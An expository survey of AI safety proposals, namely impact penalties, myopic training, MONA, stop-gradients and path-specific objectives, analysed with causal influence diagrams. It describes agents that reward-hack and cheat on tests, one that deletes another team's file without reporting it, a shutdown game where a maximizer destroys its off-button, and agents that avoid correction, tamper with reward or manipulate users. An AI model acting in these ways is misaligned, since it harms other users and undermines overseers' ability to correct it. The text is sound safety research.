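# Do side effect penalties, myopia and impact measures share one underlying mechanism?

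## The proposals and what a shared mechanism would mean

Side effect penalties, impact measures, myopic training, approval-directed agents and stop-gradients are proposals from AI safety research for limiting what an agent will influence. Researchers developed them for different problems, such as a robot that breaks a vase on its way to a goal, a recommender system that shifts its users' tastes, or a program that games its own scoring. But each proposal starts with an agent that would use some part of the world to collect reward, and changes the agent's objective or training to prevent that. Several authors have suspected that many of these proposals rely on the same operation, which removes the agent's influence on chosen variables from what it optimises.

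### Agents, rewards and policies

An agent, in this literature, is a system that observes its situation, acts, and then observes what follows. In reinforcement learning, designers attach a number, the reward, to what happens at each step. A policy is the rule by which the agent picks an action in each situation, and training searches for the policy that collects the most reward over time. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, write out what ordinary training maximises when the agent stands at step $i$:

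$$r(s_i, a_i) + \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{j=i+1}^{T} \gamma^{\,j-i}\, r(s_j, a_j)\right]$$

Here $s$ is the state of the world, $a$ the action, $T$ the last step, and $\gamma$ a discount factor between 0 and 1 that makes later reward count for less. $\mathbb{E}$ is an average over possible outcomes.

Reward counts equally towards this sum whether or not the agent obtains it in a way the designers intended. If shoving something aside now makes a large reward available next, that reward counts in favour of the shove, whatever the agent shoved. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022) write in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* that "agents maximize expected return by any means necessary".

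Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021) explain in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* why it is hard to fix this by writing a better reward. They split a reward into a part about the task and a part about how to behave in the environment regardless of the task. Designers think of the task part easily, since the task is why they built the agent. The environment part has to cover everything that should stay as it was, but nobody can list all of that, and whatever the designers leave out adds nothing to the reward.

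Current agents show this problem. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) told agents built on frontier models that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, and 33% of them cheated in the first round, before there was any teammate's work to copy. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests, includes a benchmark that measures how often agents cheat to complete ordinary tasks. In *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, Faisal (2026) reports rates ranging from 0.8% to 62.8% of runs, depending on the model, and describes one case in which an agent told to free up space in a shared cache deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was still using, and finished without reporting it. These figures measure how models behave and don't prove what their training rewarded, but the cache case is what the sum above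 would lead us to expect.

### The barging task

Farquhar, Carey and Everitt built a very small task with the same structure, which is useful for comparing the proposals. An agent is trying to reach an ice cream before it melts. If it takes the long way, it arrives late and gets a reward of 1. A person is standing on the short way, beside a river, and the agent can push them in.

| Action | Person on the path | Person in the river |
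|---|---|---|
| Take the long way | reward 1, task ends | reward 1, task ends |
| Take the short way | nothing happens | reward 10, task ends |
| Push the person | reward 0, person lands in the river | nothing happens |

An ordinary agent pushes, then takes the short way, and receives a reward of 10. The push itself earns no reward, so all of its value comes from what it makes possible one step later. The rewards don't include the person's welfare.

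The obvious fix is to penalize the agent for pushing. With a penalty of 11, pushing and then taking the short way scores −1, which is worse than taking the long way; any penalty above 9 would be enough. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt grant that this works here, but they care about cases in which nobody can specify the penalty. For these they introduce the term *delicate state*, meaning a part of the world that is hard to write a reward for and easy to harm by deliberate action. Their example is a person's political beliefs, since few people would want to specify which beliefs a recommender system should be rewarded for producing. In the barging task, the person's position stands in for a delicate state.

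The barging agent pushes the person because the person is in the way, so removing the person is a means to its goal. When the agent with the cache deleted the file to free space, the other team's loss was a by-product that was of no use to the agent. A proposal that deals with means may therefore fail to address by-products.

### Causal influence diagrams

Comparing proposals from different parts of the field requires a common notation, and most recent work uses the causal influence diagram. Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021) developed it in *Agent Incentives* to analyse what agents have reason to do. The diagram is a graph with three kinds of node: decisions, which the agent makes; utilities, which it maximises; and chance variables, which describe everything else. An arrow means that the first node directly affects the second, and the arrows never form a loop. For arrows into a decision,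 *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) instead defines the arrow as information the agent has when it decides.

The smallest interesting diagram has three nodes:

$$\text{action} \rightarrow \text{variable} \rightarrow \text{utility}$$

For a recommender system the action is what to show, the variable is the user's preferences, and the utility is the reward the system gets from the user's response. In the barging task the action is the push, the variable is where the person is, and the utility is the reward from the ice cream. (A full drawing of the barging task needs a second arrow, straight from action to utility, because the long way pays 1 wherever the person happens to be.)

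An agent has an *instrumental control incentive* over a variable if influencing that variable is a means to its utility. In the graph, this is possible only if a directed path runs from the agent's action through the variable to its utility, so the agent must be able to influence the variable and benefit from doing so. Everitt, Fox and colleagues illustrate this in *Incentives from a Causal Perspective* with a Mr Jones, who decides whether to run his sprinkler and cares how green his grass is. He has an instrumental control incentive over the grass. He has none over the weather, though he would gladly control it if he could, because no directed path runs from his sprinkler decision to the weather.

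The test uses only the arrows, so it can rule out an incentive but cannot establish that one exists for a particular set of numbers. For example, if the short way gave a reward of 0.5 instead of 10, the arrows would stay the same, but the agent would gain nothing by pushing the person.

If the arrow from the push to the person's position were deleted, no path would run through the position and the incentive would disappear. A push would still move the person in the world, but designers can calculate the agent's objective as though the arrow were missing by filling in a value for the person's position that does not depend on what the agent does. This substitution is the candidate for the shared mechanism. An objective that counts an action's effect on reward only along chosen causal paths is called a *path-specific objective*. With one that excludes the path through the person's position,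 the barging agent takes the long way.

### The proposals

A *side effect* is a change an agent makes to the world that its task did not call for. A side effect penalty, or *impact penalty*, charges the agent for such changes. Lindner and colleagues give a general formula, which in words comes to this:

$$\text{reward} = \text{specified reward} - \lambda \times \text{impact}(\text{actual state}, \text{baseline})$$

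The specified reward is the one the designers wrote down. The *baseline* is the state used for comparison, for instance the state the world would be in if the agent had done nothing. The *impact measure* is how far the actual state has moved from the baseline, and the number $\lambda$ sets how heavily that distance is penalized. With a suitable measure, the barging agent would be penalized because the person is in the river rather than on the path. Some measures compare what the agent is able to achieve, rather than the state itself. *LCO (2026)* still uses this idea, scoring each action of a language-model agent by its contribution to the task minus a penalty for potential side effects.

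*Myopic training* credits an action only with reward that arrives within a short horizon, often a single step. The single-step case is equivalent to setting $\gamma$ to 0 in the sum that ordinary training maximises, leaving only the first term. The agent gets no credit for setting up a gain beyond the horizon, however large. It can still learn behaviour that works over many steps, provided each step earns its own reward.

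An *approval-directed agent* takes the action that an overseer would rate most highly after considering it at length. *Approval* means the overseer's judgement of how good the action is, given as reward without waiting for the outcome. The agent's actions may still take the future into account, but the overseer supplies the foresight. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues combine approval with myopia in MONA ("myopic optimization with non-myopic approval"), where the agent maximises its immediate reward plus the overseer's estimate of how much the action improves future prospects. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox (2026)* reproduces one of the MONA experiments and examines a problem that the original left open, namely that the more approval depends on achieved outcomes, the closer the method comes to ordinary reinforcement learning.

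*Stop-gradients* modify how a neural network learns. A network normally learns by calculating how a small change in each of its internal numbers would change its error, then adjusting those numbers to reduce the error. The results of that calculation form the gradient. A stop-gradient is an instruction to treat some quantity as fixed in the calculation, even though the network affects it. Suppose a network's answer to one question could alter the next question. With a stop-gradient on the next question, training improves the answers without giving the network credit for making later questions easier.

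### Where the idea of one mechanism comes from

Taylor (2016) first formalized the idea in a short post, *Maximizing a quantity while ignoring effect through some channel*, and credits it to Chris Olah. The goal was a rule of the form "choose A to maximize U(C), ignoring the effect through B". In the motivating case, C is the reward signal an AI receives and B is the source code of the program that computes it. An AI that ignores the effect through B still tries to get reward, but has no incentive to rewrite the code. Taylor suggested that, more generally, something like this rule could avert any instrumental pressure that runs through a channel one can define, but noted that defining B precisely will be difficult in any practical use.

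Three years later, Demski (2019) made a broader proposal in *Partial Agency*. Two colleagues had been discussing "myopia" and "stop-gradients" respectively, and Demski proposed that both terms, along with his own "directionality", named one phenomenon, optimisation that works through some channels of influence and ignores others. The post is tentative, and Demski conceded in the comments that the notions are not equivalent and that myopia may be the weaker condition.

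Farquhar, Carey and Everitt use theorems to show that six earlier designs, including Taylor's, are special cases of the path-specific objective or close relatives of it. Most of the six guard against an agent that tampers with its reward or manipulates its users. They deliberately leave out impact measures, because they distinguish an agent that does not intend to affect a state from one that tries not to influence it. Plain myopic training is also missing, though Farquhar, Varma and colleagues later analysed MONA with the same diagrams and the same notion of incentive. The published unification therefore covers part of the family, and how much more it could cover is an open question.

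### Three versions of the claim

"These proposals share a mechanism" can mean at least three things, and the evidence for one is often weak evidence for the next.

The mildest claim is that one notation can describe all the proposals. Causal influence diagrams can also describe ordinary reinforcement learning, which Farquhar, Varma and colleagues draw side by side with MONA, so two methods aren't related just because both can be drawn this way. The notation is useful for showing how methods differ.

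A stronger claim is that the proposals share an operation. On this view, each computes the agent's objective on a graph without certain arrows, the ones that carry the action's influence to a chosen variable or from that variable on to the utility. One can check this for each proposal separately, and it may be true of only some. It looks doubtful for impact penalties. The formula of Lindner and colleagues subtracts a term that depends on the variable, so a path from the action through the variable to the utility remains, and the penalty may even have added one. Ward, Everitt and colleagues write in *Reward Hacking from a Causal Perspective* that impact measures "try *not to influence*", while path-specific objectives "*don't try to influence*". Carey, Fox and Everitt (2023) draw the same distinction in their tutorial, *Towards Causal Foundations of Safe AI*. Behaviour in a single task cannot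 show whether a proposal removes an arrow, because in the barging task a penalty of 11 and a deleted arrow both send the agent the long way round.

The strongest claim is that the proposals protect the same things under the same conditions and fail in the same ways. Even a shared operation would not be enough for this, because the protection also depends on which variable the designers pick and on the world the agent acts in. For example, MONA removes the incentive for *multi-step reward hacking*, in which an unwanted strategy earns high reward through several steps, none of which suffices alone, but it does not address a single flattering answer that a user rates too highly. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt point out that removing an incentive makes an agent safe only if the variable has *stability*, meaning that unintended influence is unlikely to harm it. They add that this assumption was unacknowledged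 in the designs they unify.

If the proposals share their guarantees, a failure in one suggests that the others may fail too, and combining two gains a designer little over using one. If they share only a notation, each needs its own evidence, and combining two might close gaps that either would leave open, or might bring back an incentive that one of them had removed.

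## Removing a chosen variable from the agent's objective

The earliest formal version of the operation is the rule in Taylor's post, *Maximizing a quantity while ignoring effect through some channel*. The AI chooses an action $A$ to maximize its utility $U(C)$, ignoring any effect $A$ has on $C$ through $B$.

The rule works with two actions at once. One comes from the AI's present behaviour, a probability distribution $d$ over actions, and it settles the value of $B$. The other comes from a distribution $d'$ that the AI might switch to, and it settles everything except $B$. The score of $d'$ is

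$$v_d(d') = \mathbb{E}\,[U(C)], \qquad A \sim d,\;\; A' \sim d',\;\; B \sim P(B \mid do(A)),\;\; C \sim P(C \mid do(A'), do(B))$$

The sign $\sim$ means "drawn from", and $do$ means setting a variable from outside instead of observing it. A distribution $d$ is optimal if no $d'$ scores higher against $d$ than $d$ itself does. Because $d$ is scored against itself, an optimal $d$ is a fixed point, and Kakutani's fixed-point theorem guarantees that at least one exists.

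### A shutdown game

Taylor applies the rule to an AI with a shutdown button, where $B$ is whether anyone presses it. If no one does, utility is the number of paperclips the AI makes. If someone does, utility depends on how the AI behaved, as shown in the last column.

| Action | What happens to the button | Utility if unpressed | Utility if pressed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shut down immediately | stays unpressed | 0 | 10 |
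| Press the button, then shut down | the AI presses it | 0 | 5 |
| Make 10 paperclips | a person presses it | 10 | 0 |
| Destroy the button, make 9 paperclips | stays unpressed | 9 | 0 |

An ordinary maximizer scores each action by what would actually happen, which gives 0, 5, 0 and 9, so it destroys the button. Under Taylor's rule, destroying the button is not a solution, because the button would be unpressed anyway, and making 10 paperclips would then have scored 10 instead of 9. No other single action is a solution either. If the AI makes 10 paperclips, someone presses the button, and given a pressed button it should have shut down. If it shuts down, nobody presses the button, and it should have made paperclips. The only solution is to choose each of those two actions with probability one half. Both then score 5, while destroying the button scores 4.5.

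So the AI leaves the button alone, as the designers wanted. It calculates a utility of 5 but actually gets 0 every time, because it shuts down exactly when nobody would press the button and makes paperclips exactly when somebody will. In a ten-step version of the game, Taylor looked for a rule that would stop the AI from making paperclips after someone had pressed the button, but found none that was reflectively stable, meaning that an AI following it would not want to replace it.

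A comment on the post raised a different problem. Suppose the AI sees the result of a fair coin toss and then makes either a paperclip or a staple. Afterwards, someone presses the button if the coin came up heads. Paperclips have value only if the button is pressed, and staples only if it is not, so the AI should make a paperclip on heads and a staple on tails. Taylor's rule doesn't produce this policy, because it takes the button's state from a separate imagined run with its own coin toss, and the coin the AI saw carries no information about that toss. The AI therefore always makes whichever object has the higher value.

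One reply held that this was correct behaviour: the coin matters only through the button, and the AI was supposed to ignore the button.

But the AI cannot influence the button in this example, so ignoring the coin makes nobody safer and only deprives the AI of useful evidence. Ignoring evidence in this way could do harm in other cases. An AI that saw people preparing to shut it down might infer that its goal was wrong and stop early, whereas an AI following Taylor's rule could carry on.

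### Nested counterfactuals and control incentives

Taylor's rule uses the value $C$ would have if the AI did one thing while $B$ took the value it would have had if the AI had done another. This is a nested counterfactual, with one "what if" inside another. *The Incentives that Shape Behaviour* (Carey, Langlois and colleagues, 2020) illustrates this with a lecturer deciding whether to put a lecture online, which affects test results both directly and by changing attendance. One can ask how students would do if the lecture stayed offline but attendance were what it would have been with the lecture online. No real class would be like that, but the answer isolates the part of the effect that comes from the change in attendance.

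The instrumental control incentive uses the same construction. Let $X$ be some variable, $X_d$ the value it would take if the agent's decision were $d$, and $U_{X_d}$ the utility if the agent acts as it does but $X$ takes that other value. The agent has an instrumental control incentive over $X$ if, for every optimal policy, there is a situation it might face and an alternative decision $d$ such that

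$$\mathbb{E}[U_{X_d} \mid \text{situation}] \neq \mathbb{E}[U \mid \text{situation}]$$

In the barging task, the agent pushes the person and then collects 10. If the person's position had stayed as it would have been without the push, the short way would have remained blocked and the agent could not have collected the 10. Because the two outcomes differ, the agent has an incentive to influence the person's position.

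Carey and colleagues introduced this definition to fix an earlier one, under which an agent had an incentive over any variable it would gain from being able to set at will. Under the earlier definition, a chess program always has an incentive over its opponent's immediate resignation, even though the program cannot cause it. *Agent Incentives* gives the concept its present name.

The graphical test follows from the definition. If no directed path leads from the decision to $X$, then $X_d$ is the same for every $d$, and the two sides are equal. If no directed path leads from $X$ to the utility, changing $X$ does not affect the utility, and the two sides are again equal. Conversely, if a directed path runs from the decision through $X$ to the utility, we can construct an example in which the two sides differ. Let the decision be 0 or 1, and let each later variable on the path, including the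 utility, copy the one before it. The agent chooses 1 and gets utility 1, but if $X$ had the value it takes under decision 0, the utility would be 0.

The test doesn't distinguish between good and bad ways of influencing a variable. *The Veto Variable* (2026) examines the case of a human who can override an AI. The AI can avoid an override by behaving well and letting the human see that accurately, or by manipulating what the human sees. Both routes pass through the human's observations, so the test finds an incentive to influence them either way. Deleting the path therefore also removes credit for honest influence. For example, a recommender system that ignores its effect on users' tastes gets no credit for introducing someone to music they come to love.

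*The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024) distinguishes intention, which concerns the reasons for which an agent chose its policy, from a control incentive, which concerns whether optimal policies would gain or lose from control over the variable. But an agent can intentionally cause an outcome only if its decision can affect that outcome and the outcome can affect its utility. Intention therefore requires the same path from decision to outcome to utility as a control incentive does, and an agent that is optimal for a graph without that path has neither.

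### Deriving the path-specific objective

Farquhar, Carey and Everitt split the state of the world at each step $t$ into a robust part $S_t$, for which designers can write a reward, and a delicate part $Z_t$. They list several reasons why designers might be unable or unwilling to reward the delicate part. There may be no defensible ranking of its values, or the designers may not trust themselves to describe one. A reward may be unenforceable, because an agent that has altered the code computing its reward may also have removed the penalty for altering it. The law may forbid rewarding the delicate part, as when it is the market price of an asset. Or the designers may want a division of roles, just as a judge applies the law without weighing the political consequences.

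Leaving $Z$ out of the reward function isn't enough, because the agent can still gain by changing $Z$ to influence $S$, the other part of the state. In the full diagram, the action and both parts of the state at one step affect both parts at the next, and all of them can affect reward.

Next, Farquhar and colleagues delete every arrow to the delicate state from an action or from the robust state, from the present step onward. Deleting the arrows from the robust state blocks indirect influence. Otherwise, a barging agent that got no credit for pushing the person could still get credit for releasing a cart that rolled into them. They keep the arrows out of the delicate state because the person's position determines whether the path is clear.

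A variable that has lost an incoming arrow still needs a value for the missing input. Pearl (2013), in *Direct and Indirect Effects*, a paper that first appeared in 2001, defined what to supply: the value that input would have had under some reference action. Call the reference, or default, action $\bar a$. The effect of a candidate action $a$ along the remaining paths is then

$$U_{a,\,Z_{\bar a}} - U_{\bar a}$$

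where $Z_{\bar a}$ is the course the delicate state would have taken under the default. The second term is the same for every candidate, so it cannot change which action comes out best, and one can drop it. That leaves a simple contrast:

$$\text{ordinary objective: } \mathbb{E}[U_{a,\,Z_a}] \qquad\qquad \text{path-specific objective: } \mathbb{E}[U_{a,\,Z_{\bar a}}]$$

An ordinary agent scores each action using the delicate state that the action would produce, whereas a path-specific agent scores every action using the delicate state that would have followed from the default. Both calculations also need an assumption about later actions, and Farquhar and colleagues assume that these come from the policy the agent currently expects to follow.

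An optimal agent for this objective behaves as an ordinary agent would in a world without the deleted arrows. It therefore has no control incentive over the delicate state, though it may still change that state as a by-product.

Taylor's rule has the same structure, with the AI's own behaviour $d$ as the default. This default changes whenever the policy does, so the rule requires a search for a fixed point. Farquhar and colleagues instead ask for a default that does not depend on the policy in training, so that the usual convergence guarantees still apply. Their version also handles the coin example, because it forecasts the delicate state from the agent's actual situation. If the coin has come up heads, the forecast is that the button is pressed, and the agent makes a paperclip.

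*Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* (Sahbane, 2023) applies the same deletion to a different variable. One of the two algorithms in the paper removes the paths that give an agent an incentive to deceive, and was tested in two small games built for the purpose.

### Choosing the default

The result can depend on which default is chosen. Pearl describes a patient who takes aspirin only when treated with a drug that works only with aspirin. The drug appears to have no direct effect if one holds aspirin at the level the patient would take untreated, which is none, but it works if one holds aspirin at some positive dose.

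An agent's designers must choose a default and then estimate how the delicate state would develop under it. Farquhar and colleagues suggest three ways to do this.

| Method | Value supplied for the delicate state | What the designers need |
|---|---|---|
| Policy baseline | what would follow if the agent used a trusted policy from here on | a simulation of the whole system |
| State baseline | what a chosen rule predicts from the current state | knowledge of how the delicate state tends to change by itself |
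| Fixed state | its current value | a record of that value, and little expected change |
| Ordinary training, for comparison | what the agent's own policy brings about | nothing further |

They regard the policy baseline as the most principled and the other two as heuristics. In all three, the supplied value must not depend, even indirectly, on the action being evaluated. Otherwise, the agent can influence the value and the control incentive returns.

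*A brief note on factoring out certain variables*, a post from the same period as Taylor's, had already proposed a fixed default in place of the AI's own behaviour. The comments on it show how this can go wrong. If the default is to act at random, people watching a random AI might never press its shutdown button. The AI would then be confident that nobody will press the button in real life, and would make no effort to check. An AI that updates its forecast as evidence comes in avoids this, but one commenter worried that it would not be reflectively stable, since it might prefer to modify itself to keep its early forecast fixed.

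Another comment describes an exploit in which the AI enters a lottery and arranges to press the button if it loses. The AI has won in every case where the button stays unpressed, so a formula that conditions on "unpressed" gives winning a probability of 1. The exploit works because conditioning treats the button's state as evidence about the lottery. Taylor's rule and the path-specific objective avoid this by setting the button's state from outside, which does not change the odds of winning.

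### The barging task

Farquhar and colleagues analyze the barging task using a fixed state. While the person is on the path, the agent scores every plan as though the person will stay there. In this calculation, pushing the person doesn't clear the path, so the short way earns 0. The agent takes the long way because it earns 1.

The rewards as given contain a tie, though. Pushing first and then taking the long way would also score 1, because the push carries no penalty and the calculation treats the person as still on the path. Any small penalty for delay, such as a discount factor just below 1, breaks the tie in favour of leaving at once. So the agent goes round because pushing gains it nothing, and no term in its objective penalises the push.

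If the person has already fallen into the river for some other reason, the fixed state is "river". The short way now scores 10, so the agent takes it. To show this, Farquhar and colleagues gave the agent a 10% chance of acting at random at each step. Sometimes it pushes the person by accident and then deliberately takes the short way.

| Agent | Behaviour | Average reward | Average reward with a penalty of 11 for pushing |
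|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | pushes, takes the short way | 10 | −1 |
| Path-specific | takes the long way | 1 | 1 |
| Path-specific, 10% random actions | adapts to where the person is | 1.43 | 0.9 |

The last column represents what the designers would want if they could write it down. By that measure, the fallible agent loses a little through its accidents, but an agent that refused the short way even after an accident would do worse. The low figures in the third column are intended, since the reward leaves out the person's welfare. The agent also has no reason to pull the person out of the river, because the objective does not reward changing the person's position in any direction.

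This result depends on choosing the default carefully. Suppose the designers used a policy baseline, but the policy they trusted was one that pushes people. The agent would then plan as though the person were about to be in the river whatever it did. It would not take the long way, would expect to collect 10 on the next step, and would be indifferent between pushing the person and waiting.

### Why experiments cannot settle the score

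The barging task is deterministic, and the designers know all its rules. In most real settings they would have to estimate $\mathbb{E}[U_{a,Z_{\bar a}}]$ from data, which raises a difficulty Pearl described in medicine. To learn a drug's effect while each patient takes the aspirin they would have taken without it, researchers would have to observe the same patient both with and without the drug. Randomly assigning patients to two groups doesn't help, because researchers would still see only one of each patient's two responses.

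In *Identifiability of Path-Specific Effects*, Avin, Shpitser and Pearl (2005) assume a causal model in which the unobserved influences on different variables are independent. They show that experiments then fail to determine a path-specific effect if and only if some variable $W$ meets three conditions: the action reaches $W$ by a path that the objective includes, $W$ reaches the outcome by a path that the objective includes, and $W$ also reaches the outcome by a path that the objective excludes. They call $W$ a *recanting witness* because calculating the effect requires $W$ to respond to one action along one path and to a different action along another.

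Their medical example is AZT, a drug for AIDS patients that can cause pneumonia. Pneumonia affects survival directly, and it also leads doctors to give antibiotics, which affect survival too. Suppose we want to know how AZT would affect survival if antibiotic use stayed as it would have been without AZT. For the direct effect on survival, we need to know whether the patient would have pneumonia with AZT. For the effect on antibiotic use, we need to know whether the same patient would have it without AZT, and we can't observe both in one patient.

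Avin and colleagues prove this by constructing two models that no experiment can tell apart. In a medical version of their example, there are three equally common types of patient, and the table shows which types develop a symptom.

| | Type 1 | Type 2 | Type 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1, untreated | no | yes | yes |
| Model 1, treated | yes | no | no |
| Model 2, untreated | yes | yes | no |
| Model 2, treated | yes | no | no |

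In both models, two thirds of untreated patients and one third of treated patients have the symptom, so no trial, however large, could distinguish the models. But treatment changes the outcome for every patient in the first model and for only a third of patients in the second. A path-specific effect that passes through a recanting witness depends on that difference.

An agent acting over several steps runs into this problem almost immediately. Its first action changes the robust state $S_1$, which affects later reward. $S_1$ would also affect the later delicate state, but the objective has deleted that arrow. For a recommender system, $S_1$ might be how long a user stays online. For the same user, the calculation must use the time they would spend online under the candidate recommendation to work out reward, and the time they would spend online under the default to work out their tastes.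 With a single step, there is no $S_1$ in between, so all the deleted arrows start at the action itself and experiments are enough for the calculation.

Beyond one step, designers need an assumption that they cannot test with data. One option is to assume that a patient's treated and untreated responses are independent. In the example above, this would imply that treatment changes the outcome for five ninths of patients, which is false in both models. *Proximal Mediation Analysis with Hidden Recanting Witnesses* (2026) likewise assumes that certain variables are independent across counterfactual worlds to identify a nested counterfactual. Avin and colleagues note that the problem does not arise in linear models, and in some cases milder assumptions give bounds on the effect rather than a single value.

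Statisticians have also looked for different quantities to measure. *On the magnitude, sign and ranking of recanting-twin path-specific effects* (2026) studies effects in which a "twin", a fresh random draw from the witness's distribution, replaces the witness on one path. Experiments can determine these effects, but the effects answer a somewhat different question. *An Interventionist Approach to Mediation Analysis* (2020) adds nodes to the graph so that different parts of a treatment act along different arrows, which turns some nested counterfactuals into ordinary interventions. If someone can build the split treatment, a future trial can test the answer. One such treatment is Pearl's example of a drug reformulated so that it no longer causes headaches.

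A simulator avoids the difficulty because it can run the same world twice. The designers run it with the default action and record the delicate state at every step. They restart it with the same random numbers and the candidate action, and overwrite the delicate state with the recording. The reward from the second run is the path-specific score. This requires a simulator that represents the delicate state well, including any parts the agent cannot observe. Nobody has such a simulator for something like a person's political beliefs.

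A poor estimate does not by itself restore the agent's incentive to change the delicate state. Farquhar and colleagues point out that all three of their methods remove the path from action to delicate state from the agent's objective, even when the value they supply is inaccurate. With an inaccurate value, the agent plans for the wrong world and may perform badly. An error in drawing the boundary between delicate and robust state is more serious. If the designers class part of a user's preferences as robust, every arrow into that part stays in place, and the agent has the same incentive to shift it as before.

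## Reward tampering and preference manipulation: designs that use the same operation

To protect a variable by substitution, designers must specify exactly what it is. That is hard for a person's political beliefs but easier for a reward function, which is usually a program in a known place. *Reward tampering* means gaining reward by changing the process that produces it. Several designs against tampering, and one against manipulating users, score the agent's actions with another value in place of the vulnerable part of that process.

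| Design | What it protects | Value it substitutes |
|---|---|---|
| Current-reward-function optimisation | the program that computes reward | the program as it stands now |
| Counterfactual reward function | the same program, including users' corrections to it | the program that would exist if the agent had followed a safe policy |
| Frozen preference model | a user's tastes | a model of those tastes that no longer changes |
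| Decoupled approval | the channel that carries an overseer's approval | the state of the channel after a separately drawn action |

Farquhar and colleagues treat all four designs as ways to estimate a path-specific objective. Each design closely matches such an objective, but the match is exact only under assumptions that differ between designs.

### Scoring the future with the present reward function

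*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2021) uses a small grid world in which an agent pushes rocks and diamonds into a goal area. Two numbers, each +1 or −1, set the reward for a rock and for a diamond. The user wants diamonds, but the program starts out rewarding rocks. If the agent passes the user, the user corrects the numbers. The agent can also flip either number by standing on a certain tile. An ordinary agent sets both to +1 and collects everything.

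Let $\Theta_t$ be the reward function in force at step $t$. An agent standing at step $k$ could maximise either of these:

$$\text{ordinary: } \sum_{t>k} R(S_t;\Theta_t) \qquad\qquad \text{current reward function: } \sum_{t>k} R(S_t;\Theta_k)$$

With the second sum, the agent gains nothing directly by flipping a number, because it scores the results with the old numbers. This is the fixed-state method from the previous section, applied to the reward function.

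But the reward function also determines what the agent will do later. If the user switches the reward from rocks to diamonds, the agent will start collecting diamonds, which its current reward function scores badly. An agent that plans for this has a reason to avoid correction, so it walks around the user and gathers rocks. Everitt and colleagues describe another agent that plans as if it will always pursue its current reward function. This agent has no reason to avoid the user, who stands on its direct route, so it receives the correction and gathers diamonds.

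Only the version that ignores future changes matches the path-specific objective. To protect the reward function, that objective must replace it everywhere, including in the forecast of the agent's later choices.

The match also requires reward to depend on the state of the world and not on the reward function itself. In addition, the reward function must be *private*, meaning that it does not directly affect the rest of the world. Suppose other people can read the reward function and will cooperate only with an agent whose goals look friendly. The agent could then win their help by changing the reward function, and that help might be valuable even by the old one. Replacing $\Theta_t$ in the sum does not prevent this. A full path-specific objective would, because it would also use the substituted reward function to predict other people's reactions.

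### What the reward function would have been

*Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) studies agents that learn their reward function while acting on it. In one of its examples, an agent is told to maximise whatever reward will be written in an envelope in an hour's time, so it can simply write its own. If the agent is instead told to maximise the reward that would have been written had nobody turned it on, writing its own is useless, because that gives no information about what would have been written.

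They call a learning process *uninfluenceable* if the reward function depends only on facts about the environment. For a history $h$ of actions and observations, and possible environments $\mu$,

$$P(R \mid h) = \sum_{\mu} P(R \mid \mu)\, P(\mu \mid h)$$

The agent's actions can change how much it knows about $\mu$, but not which $\mu$ is true.

A weaker property, *unriggability*, requires only that the agent cannot shift the expected reward function, and this isn't enough to prevent manipulation. Suppose a coin toss decides which side an agent plays at chess, and the agent earns reward if that side wins. Before the toss, the agent can swap the two rewards so that it earns reward if the other side wins. Each reward function still has a probability of one half, so the expected reward function doesn't change, but the agent makes the swap because losing on purpose is easier than winning.

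Armstrong and colleagues tested the counterfactual approach in a grid world where an agent asks a parent whether to become a banker, worth 10, or a doctor, worth 1. Each step reduces the reward by 0.1. They defined the mother's answer as correct and gave the counterfactual agent a default policy of walking straight to her. The table shows the reward each agent earned, judged by the mother's answer.

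| What the parents would answer | Ordinary learner | Counterfactual learner |
|---|---|---|
| Mother "banker", father "doctor" | asks the mother, then takes the money: 9.5 | takes the money at once: 9.9 |
| Both "doctor" | asks nobody and takes the money: −0.1 | takes the stethoscope at once: 0.9 |
| All four combinations equally likely | asks the father, who is nearer: 2.45 | asks the mother: 5.0 |

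In the second row, the ordinary learner can predict that both parents will say "doctor". But until it asks, its objective weights the two careers equally, and the money is worth 4.9 under that objective after the penalty for one step. It does better by its own objective if it never asks.

The counterfactual construction is a policy baseline, but its comparison begins at a different point from the path-specific objective's. Farquhar and colleagues' path-specific objective makes a new forecast from the actual situation at each decision, whereas the counterfactual reward function comes from a hypothetical world that diverged from the actual one at the start. Everitt and colleagues note that an agent using this reward function may ignore a real correction that nobody would have made under the safe policy. This could matter a great deal, because people often correct an agent in response to something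 it has done.

The agent also still has a reason to seek information about the counterfactual reward function. That is often useful, but Everitt and colleagues point out that it could lead the agent to interrogate a user forcefully.

Another uninfluenceable design, *direct learning*, needs no substitution. The agent treats the user's intended reward function as an unknown fact and the user's statements as evidence about it. Since the agent cannot change that fact, there is no arrow to delete. But designers must specify how statements relate to intentions, even when the agent has influenced the statements. If they get this wrong, the agent may dismiss a valid correction as uninformative.

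### Frozen preference models

*Agent Incentives* considers a recommender system that could earn more clicks by showing polarising posts that make its users more predictable. The paper proposes learning a model of the users' preferences, freezing it, and using it to provide the reward. The system then gains nothing directly from making users more predictable, because the model still represents their earlier tastes.

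Farquhar and colleagues tested this kind of substitution in a simulation with ten types of user and ten types of article. Users who click become more likely to return, and all users become more interested in whatever they are shown. Every ten steps, copies of the best recommender systems replace the worst, which favours systems that have made their users more predictable. In one variant, the researchers chose which systems to copy by scoring them as though users' preferences had stayed at their initial values. Over 2,000 steps and 100 random seeds, preferences drifted less than they did under the original scoring, and accuracy was similar. Preferences still drifted because, in this simulation, accurate recommendations strengthen users' existing interests.

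Unlike a reward program, which might affect only how reward is calculated, a user's preferences also affect what the user does next. A user whose tastes have shifted may click more and return more often, giving the system more chances to earn reward. If the frozen model replaces preferences only when scoring clicks, the system can still gain reward from the extra visits. To remove this benefit, designers would also have to use the frozen preferences to predict who returns.

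### Decoupled approval

*Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) considers an agent that can corrupt the feedback it learns from. The agent learns from an overseer's approval of single actions. Usually, it receives feedback on the action it has just taken, so training reinforces actions that inflate the feedback.

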